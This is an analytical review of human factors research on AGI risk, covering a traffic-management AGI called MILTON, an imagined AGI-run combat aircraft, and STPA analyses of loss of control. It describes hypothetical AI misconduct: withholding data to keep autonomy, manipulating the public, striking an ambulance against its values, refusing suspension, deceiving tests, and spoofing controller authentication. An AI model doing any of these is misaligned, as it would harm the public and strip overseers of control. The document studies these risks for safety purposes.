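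McLean and colleagues note that MILTON might withhold such information intentionally or unintentionally. For example, it could hide rising crash or emissions figures to avoid losing functions or autonomy. The procedure records a failed connection and a deliberate omission in the same way, although they need different remedies. A second data line would fix a failed connection but would do little to stop an AGI from withholding information on both lines.

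The number of risks in each category does not measure how likely or serious that kind of harm is. It depends largely on how finely the researchers divided the information. Only one of the 41 data items is dedicated to environmental matters and one to financial matters, and every published environmental or economic risk comes from the loss of that item. Road safety depends on many items, including hazards, incidents, road conditions and crash data. If the team had split "environmental data" into noise, exhaust and runoff, the environmental total would probably have risen without any change in the danger. For the same reason, the count of 21 risks to human control does not mean that losing control of MILTON would be a minor matter.

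The outcomes are also a matter of judgement. In the study, public transport companies overspend when financial data do not reach them, while freight companies underspend. The procedure shows analysts which broken links to examine, but they have to use their knowledge of the industry to work out what would happen.

McLean and colleagues call it a core finding that missing information could impair learning and improvement. They coded 68 risks as harming MILTON's ability to learn or improve, 186 as harming improvement of the road system, and 108 as harming both, which together make up 362 of the 363 risks. Because the label fits almost every risk, it does not help distinguish between them. The finding also follows almost directly from the method, since taking information away from someone nearly always leaves them with less to learn from.

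The underlying concern is still reasonable. According to McLean and colleagues, police crash reports already leave out much that would help prevent crashes, because officers often collect data for legal purposes. They expect that an AGI trained on these reports would fill the gaps by abductive reasoning (inferring a likely explanation) and so might reach wrong conclusions. They suggest better training data, systems that are robust to missing information, and human oversight of the reasoning.

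According to the researchers, earlier work on AGI had not identified risks like the 73 that involve public relations. If the public hears too little about how MILTON performs against its goals, people may distrust it and the government may even remove it. That would be a failure for MILTON and the people who paid for it. But the public's ability to get rid of a traffic manager it distrusts is also a safeguard for human control, and an AGI with excellent public relations would weaken that safeguard. Whether an outcome counts as a risk here therefore depends on whose goals the analyst started from.

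### Why personal apps outrank the AGI

MILTON is fairly ordinary on the measures, although one would expect it to be the most important of the 33 agents in the social network.

| Agent | Out-degree | In-degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal apps | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.054 |
| Police | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.042 |
| Social media | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.035 |
| MILTON | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
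| AGI controllers | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Threshold for a key agent | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.030 |

An out-degree of 0.59 means that MILTON sends information to 19 of the other 32 agents. Twelve agents send information to more agents than MILTON does. MILTON receives information from only 12 agents, while insurers receive it from 27.

This is because the measures count links and ignore what agents can do with them. MILTON's link to the automated vehicles could carry steering commands for every such vehicle in the state, while the link between social media and pedestrians might carry an advertisement, but each counts as one link. The measures also ignore how much an agent can work out from the information it receives. MILTON may get most of its data from a few rich sources, such as cameras and road sensors, and combine them better than anyone else could. A police force with twice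 as many contacts would therefore not necessarily have twice the influence.

The ranking of agents therefore does not show how powerful each one is, and McLean and colleagues do not treat it as if it did. They use it to support their claim that MILTON would reach cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians indirectly. It could do so through apps and social media, which score high on closeness and betweenness. MILTON could then spread misinformation and manipulate people on a large scale, as in the campaigns to push human drivers off the roads.

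The network supports part of this. MILTON would have a closeness of 0.71 if it reached 19 agents in one step and the remaining 13 in two, so the model does contain a short indirect route from MILTON to every road user. But high scores for apps do not show that MILTON would use apps as its route. Showing that would require a list of the agents that both receive information from MILTON and send it to cyclists, which the published measures do not include.

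The discussion also lists social media, the media and personal apps as the three agents with the highest closeness, but the study's table puts the police second. The omission matters because the police are also a short route to road users, but one where people can question a message or decline to act on it, while an app may deliver whatever it receives. If the worry is manipulation, the number of links matters less than whether anyone along the route can stop the message.

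McLean and colleagues assume that MILTON will put its self-generated goals first, and a diagram of who communicates with whom cannot confirm this. Breaking a link could not have revealed the risk of manipulation through apps, because that manipulation requires the links to work. The risk came from examining the intact network and asking what a capable agent might do with it, which is a different exercise from the one that produced the 363 rows.

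The measures may be more useful for studying the controllers. They receive information from nine agents, and only three of the other 32 agents receive it from fewer. Very few routes run through them. The model's designers, who were thinking about safety, gave the people responsible for MILTON a peripheral place in the network. This may simply be a realistic guess about how a government would staff such a system. Either way, an obvious test is to connect the controllers directly to more of the agents that MILTON deals with and recalculate the measures.

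The information network has a similar oddity. Fourteen other pieces of information link to complaints from the public, which link to only one. In the model, many things give rise to complaints, but complaints have little effect on what else MILTON or its controllers might know.

### MILTON's 31 links and the other 500

The account of the social network appears inconsistent. McLean and colleagues write that it included only interactions between MILTON and the 32 other agents, which allows at most 64 links, counting both directions. Yet they report 546 links and a density of 0.51. These two figures closely match, so 546 is not a misprint. A network of 33 agents can have 33 × 32 = 1,056 one-way links, and 546 is 0.52 of that. With only MILTON's links, the density could not exceed 0.06.

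The table of measures confirms that the larger network existed. In a network made up only of MILTON's links, every route between two other agents would have to pass through MILTON, and all the others would score zero for betweenness. None of them does. Personal apps would have at most one outgoing link, to MILTON, and the table gives them 27. (The table does not quite agree with the reported total either. Its out-degrees imply 584 links, as do its in-degrees, and the study does not account for the difference.)

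The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated the measures on a full network and then broke only the links that began or ended at MILTON. Every published row from the social network has MILTON at one end, and the number of risks also fits. MILTON's degrees imply 19 outgoing and 12 incoming links, and 222 risks from 31 links is about seven per link, compared with just over four in the Hawk study. Breaking all 546 links would have produced fewer than one risk for every two links, which is hard to believe when each link carries at least one piece of information.

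On this reading, the study tested about 6% of the links in its social network. The earlier comparison with darknet markets also needs care. McLean and colleagues note that networks of 12 or 13 agents in those markets had densities between 0.20 and 0.26. They conclude that the road network is unusually well connected, especially since density normally falls as networks grow. That may be true of the full network, but they searched a different network for risks.

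The restriction especially affects the study's most interesting conclusion. If MILTON has to reach cyclists through apps, the links from apps to cyclists are among the most important in the model. An app that failed to pass on a hazard warning could get someone killed, but the analysis would leave out this failure because MILTON is at neither end of the link. In the four-agent network, the same rule would drop the link from vehicles to road users, so the analysis would also miss the case of a pedestrian who steps into the road because the vehicle has not signalled that it is about to drive on.

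The researchers did not break all 546 links because, at seven risks per link, that would have produced nearly 4,000 rows for one person to write and another to check. They also left out the effects of connecting MILTON to the internet, including cyber-attacks on it, because they were studying what happens when information does not arrive rather than how it travels.

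## Breaking the functions of a system: the combat aircraft study and its controls

The eight researchers who did the road study also analysed an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft system run by an AGI. They used another method, broken-nodes analysis (WDA-BN), which can cover failures that do not begin with missing information. Analysts take the purposes, values, functions, processes and objects listed in a work domain analysis of the system, suppose that each fails in turn, and trace the effects.

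### Five levels, from purposes to equipment

A work domain analysis shows what a system is for and what means it has, but not who does what or in which order. *With Crisis Comes Opportunity*, a study of an Australian football department, calls this an "event and actor independent" description. One diagram of an aircraft system would apply to both a training flight and a battle. *Work Domain Analysis*, a methodology report by Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan for Australia's defence research organisation, explains the technique using an ordinary home, which every reader knows.

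*Sports Organizations as Complex Systems* (Hulme, McLean and colleagues, 2019) applied it to an elite Australian netball club. The five levels used in that paper appear below, with examples from the club and invented examples for a combat aircraft.

| Level | What it contains | Netball club | Combat aircraft (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | What the system is for, and outside constraints on it | Win the national championship | Protect friendly troops |
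| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress towards the purposes | Uphold a positive reputation | Attacks stopped; civilians unharmed |
| Purpose-related functions | What the system has to do to achieve its purposes | Play netball; engage with fans | Identify targets; strike targets |
| Object-related processes | What the objects can do, and their limits | Branding and advertising | Produce images of the ground |
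| Physical objects | Equipment, buildings and other resources | Office headquarters; information technology | Infrared camera |

"Means-ends" links join items on neighbouring levels. Links upwards from an item give the reason for it, and links downwards give the means of achieving it. The aircraft identifies targets to stop attacks without harming civilians, and it identifies them by producing images of the ground. One item can have several means, and several functions can compete for the same means. If the aircraft also navigated by its camera, it might be unable to watch a road and find its way home at the same time.

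Early in the nine-step procedure that Hulme and colleagues followed, analysts have to decide where the system ends, and this choice matters a great deal for an AGI. The netball researchers included the local council, the sponsors, the sport's governing body and a university. If the analysts of an aircraft stopped at the squadron, they would leave out the company that trained the AGI and the ministry that set its rules, so they could not study what happens when functions at either one break.

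They also have to judge how far physical processes, rather than people's intentions, govern the system. Hulme and colleagues put nuclear power stations near one end of this range and universities and sports organisations near the other. An ordinary aircraft belongs nearer the power stations, because physics and engineering determine most of what it can do. An AGI that chose its own way of pursuing a mission would move the aircraft towards the other end without changing its appearance.

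The netball study drew on people with experience of the system it described, which no study of an AGI can do. Thirteen people from all levels of the club and its partners, including players, coaches and board members, drafted the diagram in a workshop, and the researchers then added the links using recordings, documents and field notes. Nobody has commanded an aircraft run by an AGI, so pilots and drone operators could check the lower levels of a diagram of one, which contain cameras and radios, but could not say from experience how an AGI would treat the values near the top.

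### What a broken node shows

Suppose that the infrared camera on the invented aircraft ices over. The analyst follows the links upwards:

1. The camera (object) stops working.
2. The aircraft cannot produce clear images of the ground (process).
3. It can no longer identify targets reliably (function).
4. It may miss the attackers, or strike an ambulance that it mistakes for a supply truck (values).
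5. The troops lose their protection (purpose).

The effect splits at the fourth step because identifying targets serves two values. At every step, the analyst also asks whether something else could do the same job. If the aircraft carried a radar that could image the ground, the chain might stop at the second step.

A failure near the top of the diagram can happen even when all the equipment works. Suppose that "civilians unharmed" stops affecting the AGI's decisions while everything else works. The camera shows an ambulance, the aircraft correctly identifies it, and the AGI works out that the wounded fighters inside will rejoin the attack within a month. It destroys the ambulance. Broken-links analysis would not identify this failure, because every piece of information arrived.

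Broken-nodes analysis might also miss this case. The broken value leads up to "protect friendly troops", and the aircraft has protected them. The analyst will see the harm only if the top level also contains something that the strike violates. The table defines that level to include outside constraints, so a careful analyst would have put the law of armed conflict there, but a less careful one could work through the whole diagram and find nothing wrong with the strike.

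The method also cannot break an agent, since the diagram leaves agents out. It therefore represents a failure of "Identify targets" in the same way whether the AGI, a human operator or a maintenance crew caused it. An early trial on rail level crossings had already shown this limit. This is a good reason to add broken-links analysis, which would record failures such as the ground commander not telling the aircraft about an ambulance on the road.

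### Three papers about one imagined aircraft

The aircraft study is an "envisioned world" analysis, in which researchers describe in detail a system that does not yet exist so that they can analyse it. In their 2022 conference paper, Salmon and colleagues applied only broken-nodes analysis. They concluded that the most critical risks come from the AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of other values in the system, or becoming "super-intelligent" and impossible for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

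The following year, Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023) analysed the aircraft system with three methods in *Summoning the demon?* and stated the same conclusion in almost the same words. In *When tomorrow comes*, a longer article in *Applied Ergonomics*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) used broken nodes and broken links together and sorted the risks into five categories. Their abstract doesn't give a total number of risks to compare with the road study's 363.

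The same eight people wrote all three papers and the road study, so agreement between the papers is not replication. The extra methods did not change the main conclusion. This could mean that the conclusion holds however one analyses the aircraft, or that none of the methods contributed much to it.

The aircraft in the study is less hypothetical than its AGI. General Atomics showed its semi-autonomous and autonomous combat jets, including the YFQ-42A, at a conference in Rome in November 2025, according to OECD's *Deployment of AI-Enabled Autonomous Combat Drones Raises Future Risks* (2025). In July 2026, BAE Systems unveiled Brontanax, which OECD's *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax* (2026) describes as Britain's first autonomous uncrewed combat aircraft, designed for electronic warfare and precision strikes. Brown found that US Air Force budget requests show planned funding for autonomous combat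 aircraft rising steeply from 2026 to 2029, even though some senior leaders and technologists doubt that fully autonomous tactical aircraft are feasible or wise. Nobody claims that these aircraft carry an AGI, but their development means that air forces will settle many questions about command, maintenance and recall for autonomous aircraft before an AGI could fly one.

### The five categories of risk

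The conference papers make clear what the researchers mean by goal alignment and super-intelligence risks. Over-control is the least obvious of the other three names. It most naturally means that people restrict the AGI too tightly, since an AGI that took too much control for itself would fit better under super-intelligence. Invented incidents with the aircraft illustrate all five risks.

| Category | What goes wrong | Invented example |
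|---|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | The system does its job badly or not at all | An iced camera leads the aircraft to mistake an ambulance for a supply truck |
| Goal alignment | The AGI achieves its goals at the expense of other values | The aircraft recognises the ambulance and strikes it to reduce later attacks |
| Super-intelligence | The AGI becomes so capable that people can no longer manage it | The AGI revises its tactics after every flight, and no officer can tell whether the new ones are lawful |
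| Over-control | People restrict the AGI so tightly that it cannot do its job | The aircraft has to wait for approval before it turns to avoid a missile, and the missile hits it |
| Enfeeblement | People lose skills and judgement that they have handed over | After ten years of AGI planning, officers cannot plan a mission when the AGI is out of service |

The ambulance is destroyed in two of these rows, and an investigator who saw only the wreck could not tell which category applied. The two cases need different remedies, because a better camera would prevent the first strike but might make the second more accurate.

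Salmon and colleagues judge that existing defence design processes can manage most of the sub-optimal performance risks. Armed forces already write requirements for equipment, test it against them, and maintain and modify it in service. Engineers can extend this work to AI. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), for example, applies failure-mode analysis to an AI assistant for command and control. Salmon and colleagues argue that controls for the other four categories of risk still need to be developed.

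They also claim that conventional safety management has never encountered or dealt with two of the categories, goal alignment and super-intelligence. Safety managers normally assume that equipment has no goals of its own, so harm comes from equipment working badly and better performance makes it safer. A misaligned AGI can do more harm as its performance improves, and it would score perfectly on a test of whether the aircraft finds and hits its targets. Safety managers also assume that the equipment they approved will stay roughly the same, and that its supervisors understand it well enough to step in. An AGI that kept improving after the air force accepted it would undermine both assumptions.

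Over-control and enfeeblement are older problems. Soldiers have long complained of rules that stop them from responding in time, and automation researchers have described since at least the 1980s how pilots and plant operators lose skills they no longer practise.

The claim that misaligned goals are a new problem is strongest for equipment. People and organisations have always pursued one goal at the expense of others. A commander may kill too many civilians in taking a town, and a ferry company may put punctuality ahead of checking the doors. Safety managers have dealt with this for decades through law, supervision, incentives and the threat of dismissal or prison. HFE researchers treat organisations as parts of the system, so they can hardly call the problem entirely unknown. The new difficulty is that most of these remedies rely on somebody who fears punishment or cares about a reputation.

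### Whether the method produced the categories

The researchers had thought about misaligned goals and loss of control well before they modelled the aircraft, so these ideas did not come from the hierarchy of cameras, functions and values. Six of the eight wrote the 2021 literature review, whose six categories include unsafe goals and an AGI removing itself from its owners' control. In December 2020, five of them published a popular article about an AI "SantaNet" that, according to its title, might end up destroying the world.

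Other writers have reached similar categories without any ergonomic method. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarizes seven other classifications, which together include misalignment, loss of control or "rogue" AI, overreliance, and mistakes or malfunctions. These correspond roughly to four of the five aircraft categories. The loosest match is between overreliance and enfeeblement, because a person can rely on a machine too much without having lost any skill.

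One sign that the analysis contributed something is that none of the seven classifications has a heading like over-control. A means-ends diagram could well lead analysts to this problem, because it would link "human approval of strikes" upwards to both civilian safety and the speed with which the aircraft stops an attack. When analysts break that node, they see the harm from too little control. When they then consider how to strengthen it, they see that more control could slow the aircraft's response. However, a defence expert might have raised the same problem early on without a diagram.

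The aircraft categories also differ in that none of the five covers misuse or malicious actors, although the system is a weapon and five of the seven classifications have such a category. A commander could, for example, order an unlawful strike that an obedient AGI would carry out well. The researchers knew of this danger, since Tony Carden and Neville Stanton, two of the eight, listed malicious use among the main risks of AGI in the 2023 article that asked ten researchers for their views. Individual cases of misuse may fall under one of the five headings, but if the analysts had simply copied out their prior beliefs, misuse would probably have its own heading. The omission more likely comes from the imagined system, because analysts who start from the purposes of a legitimate air force will tend to look for what frustrates those purposes.

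The method therefore seems to have shown the researchers where failures could occur, while most of the reasons for those failures came from their knowledge of the AGI literature. In the ambulance example, an analyst can use the diagram to suppose that "civilians unharmed" has failed, but not to work out that the AGI might abandon that value because it is good at forecasting who will return to battle. Identifying risks from super-intelligence depends even more on the analysts' own knowledge. Breaking the "human supervision" node produces a loss of supervision, which a broken radio could also cause, so the idea that the AGI has outgrown its supervisors must come from the analysts.

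This limits how much the study adds to the case for taking the two categories seriously, though they may still be right. An analyst who doubted that an AGI would become super-intelligent could work through the same diagram and end up with four categories.

### Controls on developers, in the AGI and around it

The 2024 article proposes controls on AGI developers, within the AGI itself and in the broader sociotechnical system. Salmon, Hancock and Carden had named the same three groups in 2019, before they or their colleagues had analysed any imagined AGI in detail. The researchers brought this grouping to the aircraft study and used the analysis to suggest controls for each group. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, a page on the University of the Sunshine Coast's website, describes a three-year project to design and test controls in all three.

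**Controls on developers** could work through procurement. An air force could refuse to buy the aircraft until an independent assessor had examined how the manufacturer trained the AGI and what it had done to look for misaligned goals. In 2026, outside auditing of leading AI companies in the United States rests partly on voluntary commitments. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that companies had signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A defence ministry has more leverage than the public because it can write an audit into the contract and withhold payment.

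**Controls within the AGI** range from decision rules to "common sense" and vary greatly in difficulty. A rule that the aircraft may attack only inside an area a commander has marked is easy to state, and testers can check it in a simulator by placing targets just outside that area. Nobody has a comparable test for common sense, which must cover cases that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee.

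Even simple limits on AI systems are hard to guarantee in 2026. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model after tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This requirement is much the same as the commander's line on the map.

**Controls in the wider system** include maintenance, infrastructure, regulation and monitoring. Some would work regardless of the AGI's goals, as long as it could not bypass them. If ground crews load only enough fuel and weapons for one mission, the aircraft has to come back to people who can decide not to refuel it.

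Early monitoring efforts exist as of 2026. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, adapts "indications and warning", a way of watching for signs that tend to come before an event. IST plans to keep monitoring with this method and to publish concrete measures against the risk later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, the source of the entries on Brontanax and the YFQ-42A. According to both entries, the aircraft have caused no harm so far. A monitor of public events can be used to count incidents, but it could not have shown an air force that its AGI had begun to disregard a value. To detect that, somebody would have to examine the AGI's decisions on flights where nothing went wrong.

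A control can reduce one of the five risks and increase another. The commander's line on the map would guard against a misaligned AGI, but it would also stop a well-behaved one from pursuing attackers who cross it, which is over-control. Officers could avoid enfeeblement by planning every tenth mission themselves, but the AGI would have planned some of those missions better. The Hawk flights that Stanton and Harvey analysed involved the same kind of trade-off. Analysts who add a control to the diagram therefore have to repeat the whole analysis, as the 2019 article recommended, instead of checking only the risk that prompted the control.

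### Hancock, Salmon and the timing of controls

Peter Hancock's article *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions* (2022) drew several published commentaries. According to one of them, *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions* (2021), which appeared ahead of the journal issue, Hancock traces the development of autonomous agents to a point in the near future when machines become truly independent. He sees great promise in this but also serious, even existential, threats, and he proposes ways humanity could prepare.

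Salmon wrote another of the commentaries. He had already written with Hancock, in 2019 and 2021, that work on AGI safety could not wait. In the commentary, he argues that controls must be in place before anyone deploys such agents.

Safety has usually improved after accidents. Investigators examine a crash, find the cause and change the design or the rules, and the next aircraft is safer. That works as long as people can still learn and make changes after each accident, but they might not get a second attempt with an AGI that had escaped its controllers. This is a reason to put controls in place before deployment. Designers also have far more freedom then, because they can still change an aircraft's goals without the aircraft being able to prevent it.

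The main difficulty is designing controls for a system whose details nobody knows. Designers writing rules in 2024 for an imagined aircraft may restrict something harmless and miss the behaviour that matters, so early controls also risk over-control. This matters less for controls that depend on few details. The one-mission fuel load would make sense for almost any aircraft, with or without an AGI, whereas a detailed code of machine ethics for combat depends on how the AGI represents people, orders and harm.

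Hancock's pessimism also bears on which controls to build first. In the 2023 article, he wrote that an evolving AGI would try to throw off the limits people place on it and would probably succeed, perhaps in a tiny fraction of a second. If he is right, decision rules inside the AGI and officers watching it from outside would soon fail. Controls on developers would matter most, because they apply before an AGI exists to resist them. They would still face the problem Hancock raised, that companies drop good design practice when it threatens their profits.

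In *The Intentions of Washing Machines*, Harper doubts a different part of the article, Hancock's claim that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware, which Harper considers the most important. The group's statements on this differ. UniSC's project page predicts that AGIs will have "their own thoughts, worries, feelings", while the 2019 article held that an AGI could do great harm without consciousness or emotions. The aircraft study depends only on the 2019 position. An AGI could destroy an ambulance to reduce later attacks with only a forecast and a goal, and the officers who have to stop it face the same problem whether or not it is conscious.

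## Modelling control and feedback: STAMP, STPA and loss of control

The diagrams in the road and aircraft studies do not show who has authority over whom. A link in a broken-links network shows that two agents exchange information, but not whether one can give the other orders, and a work domain analysis contains no agents at all. Much of the concern about AGI is about authority, because loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Safety engineers have a separate approach to such questions, based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed. They apply it to new designs with a hazard analysis method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

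### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson and Thomas's (2018) STPA handbook describes a Tupolev airliner's landing in Moscow in 2012. Airliners slow down partly by reversing engine thrust. This is dangerous in the air, so software blocks the reversers until sensors show that the aircraft is on the ground. This aircraft touched down softly and a little late in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reversers stayed shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened as usual and, with little runway left, quickly applied high engine power. This pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

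In this account the software did what its designers intended, and the pilots did what had always worked. STAMP treats the accident as a failure of control. Every system has safety constraints, conditions that must hold to avoid harm, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well. Somebody or something has to enforce each constraint, and an accident happens when the enforcement is inadequate. The cause can be a broken part, a false belief, a delayed signal or a rule that does not fit the situation.

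In STAMP, "control" includes backup equipment and interlocks as well as maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture. Air traffic control is a typical example. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at five o'clock, so a controller with authority over the airlines keeps aircraft apart and traffic moving, sometimes to the disadvantage of a particular flight.

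Many older methods estimate how often each part fails and combine the figures, which works if the parts fail independently. The maker of one airliner's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but its valves did not work because the same malfunction had shut down the unit that powered them.

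Leveson and Thomas regard the older view as a special case of STAMP, so analysts who adopt STAMP can still record broken parts. They also write that in comparisons STPA found every cause that traditional methods found, and many more, but they developed and teach the method themselves.

### STPA's four steps

Analysts using STPA work through four steps:

1. They name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and turn each hazard into a constraint.
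2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, by which actions and with what feedback.
3. They ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. The answers are the unsafe control actions.
4. They work out why each unsafe control action might happen, and why a safe one might have no effect.

A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Separating hazards from losses keeps analysts focused on what designers can change. For example, a radioactive release from a plant is a hazard and the resulting deaths are a loss, because whether the release kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which engineers cannot control. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the plant must not release radioactive material.

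In the control structure, each controller sits above whatever it controls, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller has a way of choosing its actions and a "process model", its beliefs about the thing it controls. The Tupolev's pilots had a wrong process model because they believed the reversers were open. A line in the diagram shows only that one party can send another a command. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not imply obedience, so analysts can include an AGI without assuming that it does what people tell it.

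They recognise four kinds of unsafe control action, and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- The controller does not provide the action, and this causes a hazard. The brakes do not come on after landing.
- The controller provides the action, and this causes a hazard. The brakes come on during a normal take-off.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes come on too long after touchdown.
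- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete, because a command either comes or does not, and a command that comes can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. Analysts can still overlook the circumstances in which a command does harm, which every entry has to state. Existing safeguards do not remove an entry. Missing automatic braking stays on the list even if the pilots can brake by hand, because manual braking could fail too.

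In the last step, analysts look for causes. A controller may give an unsafe command, or fail to give a necessary one, because it has broken down, its decision rules are poor, another controller has given it a bad instruction, or its process model is wrong. If the analysts are also considering security, they ask how an adversary could block or fake commands or feedback.

### Suspending a traffic AGI

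The invented network of a traffic AGI, its controllers, automated vehicles and road users can also illustrate STPA. Suppose the controllers can suspend the AGI's command of the vehicles. While they maintain the suspension, the vehicles drive themselves slowly using simpler onboard software.

The loss is death or injury on the roads. The hazard is that vehicles do not have enough room to stop at their current speed, so the constraint is that they must always have enough room. In the control structure, the controllers command the AGI, which commands the vehicles, and the vehicles' reports reach the controllers only through the AGI.

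| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The controllers do not suspend the AGI while it is sending vehicles over an icy bridge at full speed |
| Provided | The controllers suspend the AGI while vehicles are travelling in tight convoys that only the AGI can keep apart |
| Wrong time | The controllers suspend the AGI after fast vehicles have already reached the ice |
| Wrong duration | The controllers lift the suspension while the bridge is still icy and the AGI still has no record of the ice |

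The table shows a problem that neither the icy bridge nor the convoys would reveal on its own. If a tight convoy approaches the ice, the controllers create a hazard whether or not they suspend the AGI. Better training would not help them, so the designers have to change the system, for example by requiring that a convoy can spread out without the AGI.

An AGI that understood the convoys might refuse the suspension, and it would be right to do so. Leveson and Thomas accept that people may sometimes want a controller's commands ignored, and pilots may disobey air traffic control to save a flight. But if the AGI could refuse whenever it judged a suspension dangerous, the controllers could not rely on being able to suspend it when its judgement was wrong, as on the icy bridge.

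To find a cause, analysts can take the case in which the controllers fail to suspend the AGI and work backwards:

1. The controllers do not act because they believe that the bridge is dry.
2. They believe this because their screens show an open road and no warnings.
3. The screens show only what the AGI passes on, and the AGI never received a report of ice.
4. A vehicle recorded the ice when it skidded, but it was out of radio contact.

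A better radio would remove the fourth cause. The third is more serious, because the controllers depend on the AGI for the evidence they need to suspend it. An ice sensor that reported directly to the controllers would solve the problem on this bridge, even if the AGI withheld the report.

The controllers might also issue the command to suspend the AGI in time, but the command might not work. If it has to pass through the AGI, the AGI could keep directing the vehicles because of a fault or because it has decided to. Designers could instead design the system to send the command straight to the vehicles, which would then stop accepting the AGI's instructions.

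### The same roads under broken-links analysis

Broken-links analysts would examine nine failures in this network, one for each piece of information that might not arrive. Their results would only partly overlap with those from STPA.

| What happens | Broken-links analysis | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The report of ice does not reach the AGI | Found, as a missing item | Found, as a cause of the controllers' failure to suspend the AGI |
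| The controllers suspend the AGI while vehicles are in tight convoys | Missed, because the command arrives | Found, as a command that does harm |
| The AGI receives an objective that people chose badly | Missed, because the objective arrives | Found, if the list of losses covers the result |
| A vehicle does not signal to a pedestrian that it is about to drive on | Found, as a missing item | Easy to miss, because the signal is neither a command nor feedback |

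The convoy case shows the difference most clearly. The nearest entry in a broken-links table would be that the controllers' commands do not reach the AGI, but in a tight convoy that failure would prevent the crash.

STPA also helps with badly chosen objectives. Setting an objective is a control action, so analysts have to ask when it would be unsafe. An order to minimise crashes by any means, for instance, could lead MILTON, the AGI in the road study, to campaign against human drivers. If the analysts have listed only death and injury as losses, the campaign will look like a success because crashes fall. They would find the problem only if they had also listed a loss such as the public losing its say in transport policy.

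The pedestrian's case favours the broken-links method over STPA. A vehicle does not control a pedestrian, so the signal between them does not fit naturally among commands and feedback. Leveson and Thomas allow analysts to include other kinds of information in a control structure, and a careful team might identify the accident by asking when it is unsafe for a vehicle to move off. But broken-links analysts identify it more directly, because they examine every message in the same way.

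They can also include organisations that have no authority over each other, as in the road study's example of crash data that never reach vehicle manufacturers. STPA analysts would find this gap only if their control structure were wide enough to show manufacturers controlling vehicle design. They would have less to read, however, because STPA keeps only what leads to a listed hazard.

### What the human factors group took from STAMP

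McLean and colleagues used STAMP in the road study only as a source of information about present-day roads. They took a STAMP control structure from Read and McLean and drew on it twice, first when describing MILTON in a work domain analysis and then when building the networks. None of the 363 risks came from a list of unsafe control actions.

The difference affects what the study could learn about human control. Its information network has a single entry for "commands", so instructions to reroute traffic and to shut MILTON down count as the same item. STPA analysts would treat them as separate control actions and examine each for all four kinds of unsafe action.

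A search found no study in which the group applied STPA itself to an AGI, although one may exist. Salmon and colleagues used other methods in their 2022 paper on the combat aircraft and in their 2024 article. Their 2023 conference paper on the same aircraft, which used three methods, is the most likely to include an STPA analysis.

Scott McLean has doubts about using hierarchical methods for networked systems, and gives STAMP as an example of such a method. Control structures are more flexible than his doubts suggest. According to Leveson and Thomas, two controllers can share a process or communicate as equals, and a controller can bypass the level below it. McLean's doubts are more justified where nobody has clear authority. In the road study, MILTON, the police, insurers and phone apps all influence one another, but few can give each other orders, so a control structure would show little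 of what happens between them.

### A control loop with an AI inside it

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STPA to loss of control over AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They point out that people use "loss of control" for very different things, such as a powerful AI suddenly escaping from a developer's laboratory or a dependence on AI that grows over many years. They wanted a common way to describe how such events come about, and a set of prompts for engineers responsible for systems that contain AI.

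They chose a very simple control loop. Human controllers supervise a process that contains an AI already in operation. They act on it through an "actuator", such as a software update or an emergency shutdown, and learn about it through a "sensor", such as a sample of its outputs. The researchers then went round the loop and asked how an AI could make each part fail. The main table in their paper links each failure to the features of AI behind it. Some of the links are these:

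| Part of the loop | Feature of AI | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers' decisions | It is valuable, and people depend on it | They see that they should shut it down but are unwilling to |
| Controllers' decisions | It works much faster than people | They have to act on predictions of its behaviour, which are likely to be poor |
| Controllers' beliefs | It understands its own situation and can deceive | It behaves well in tests, so they wrongly conclude that it shares their goals |
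| Controllers' beliefs | New abilities emerge | They rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system |
| Process containing the AI | It acts on its own goals | It obeys only the commands that do not interfere with them |
| Actuator | It acts autonomously | It manipulates the check on who is giving orders and treats a real controller as an impostor |

Readers can use the table in either direction. An engineer can start from a failure, such as controllers not using a kill switch in time, and look for its causes. A regulator can start from a feature of AI, such as deception, and see which failures it might lead to. The researchers call the table preliminary and do not claim it is exhaustive.

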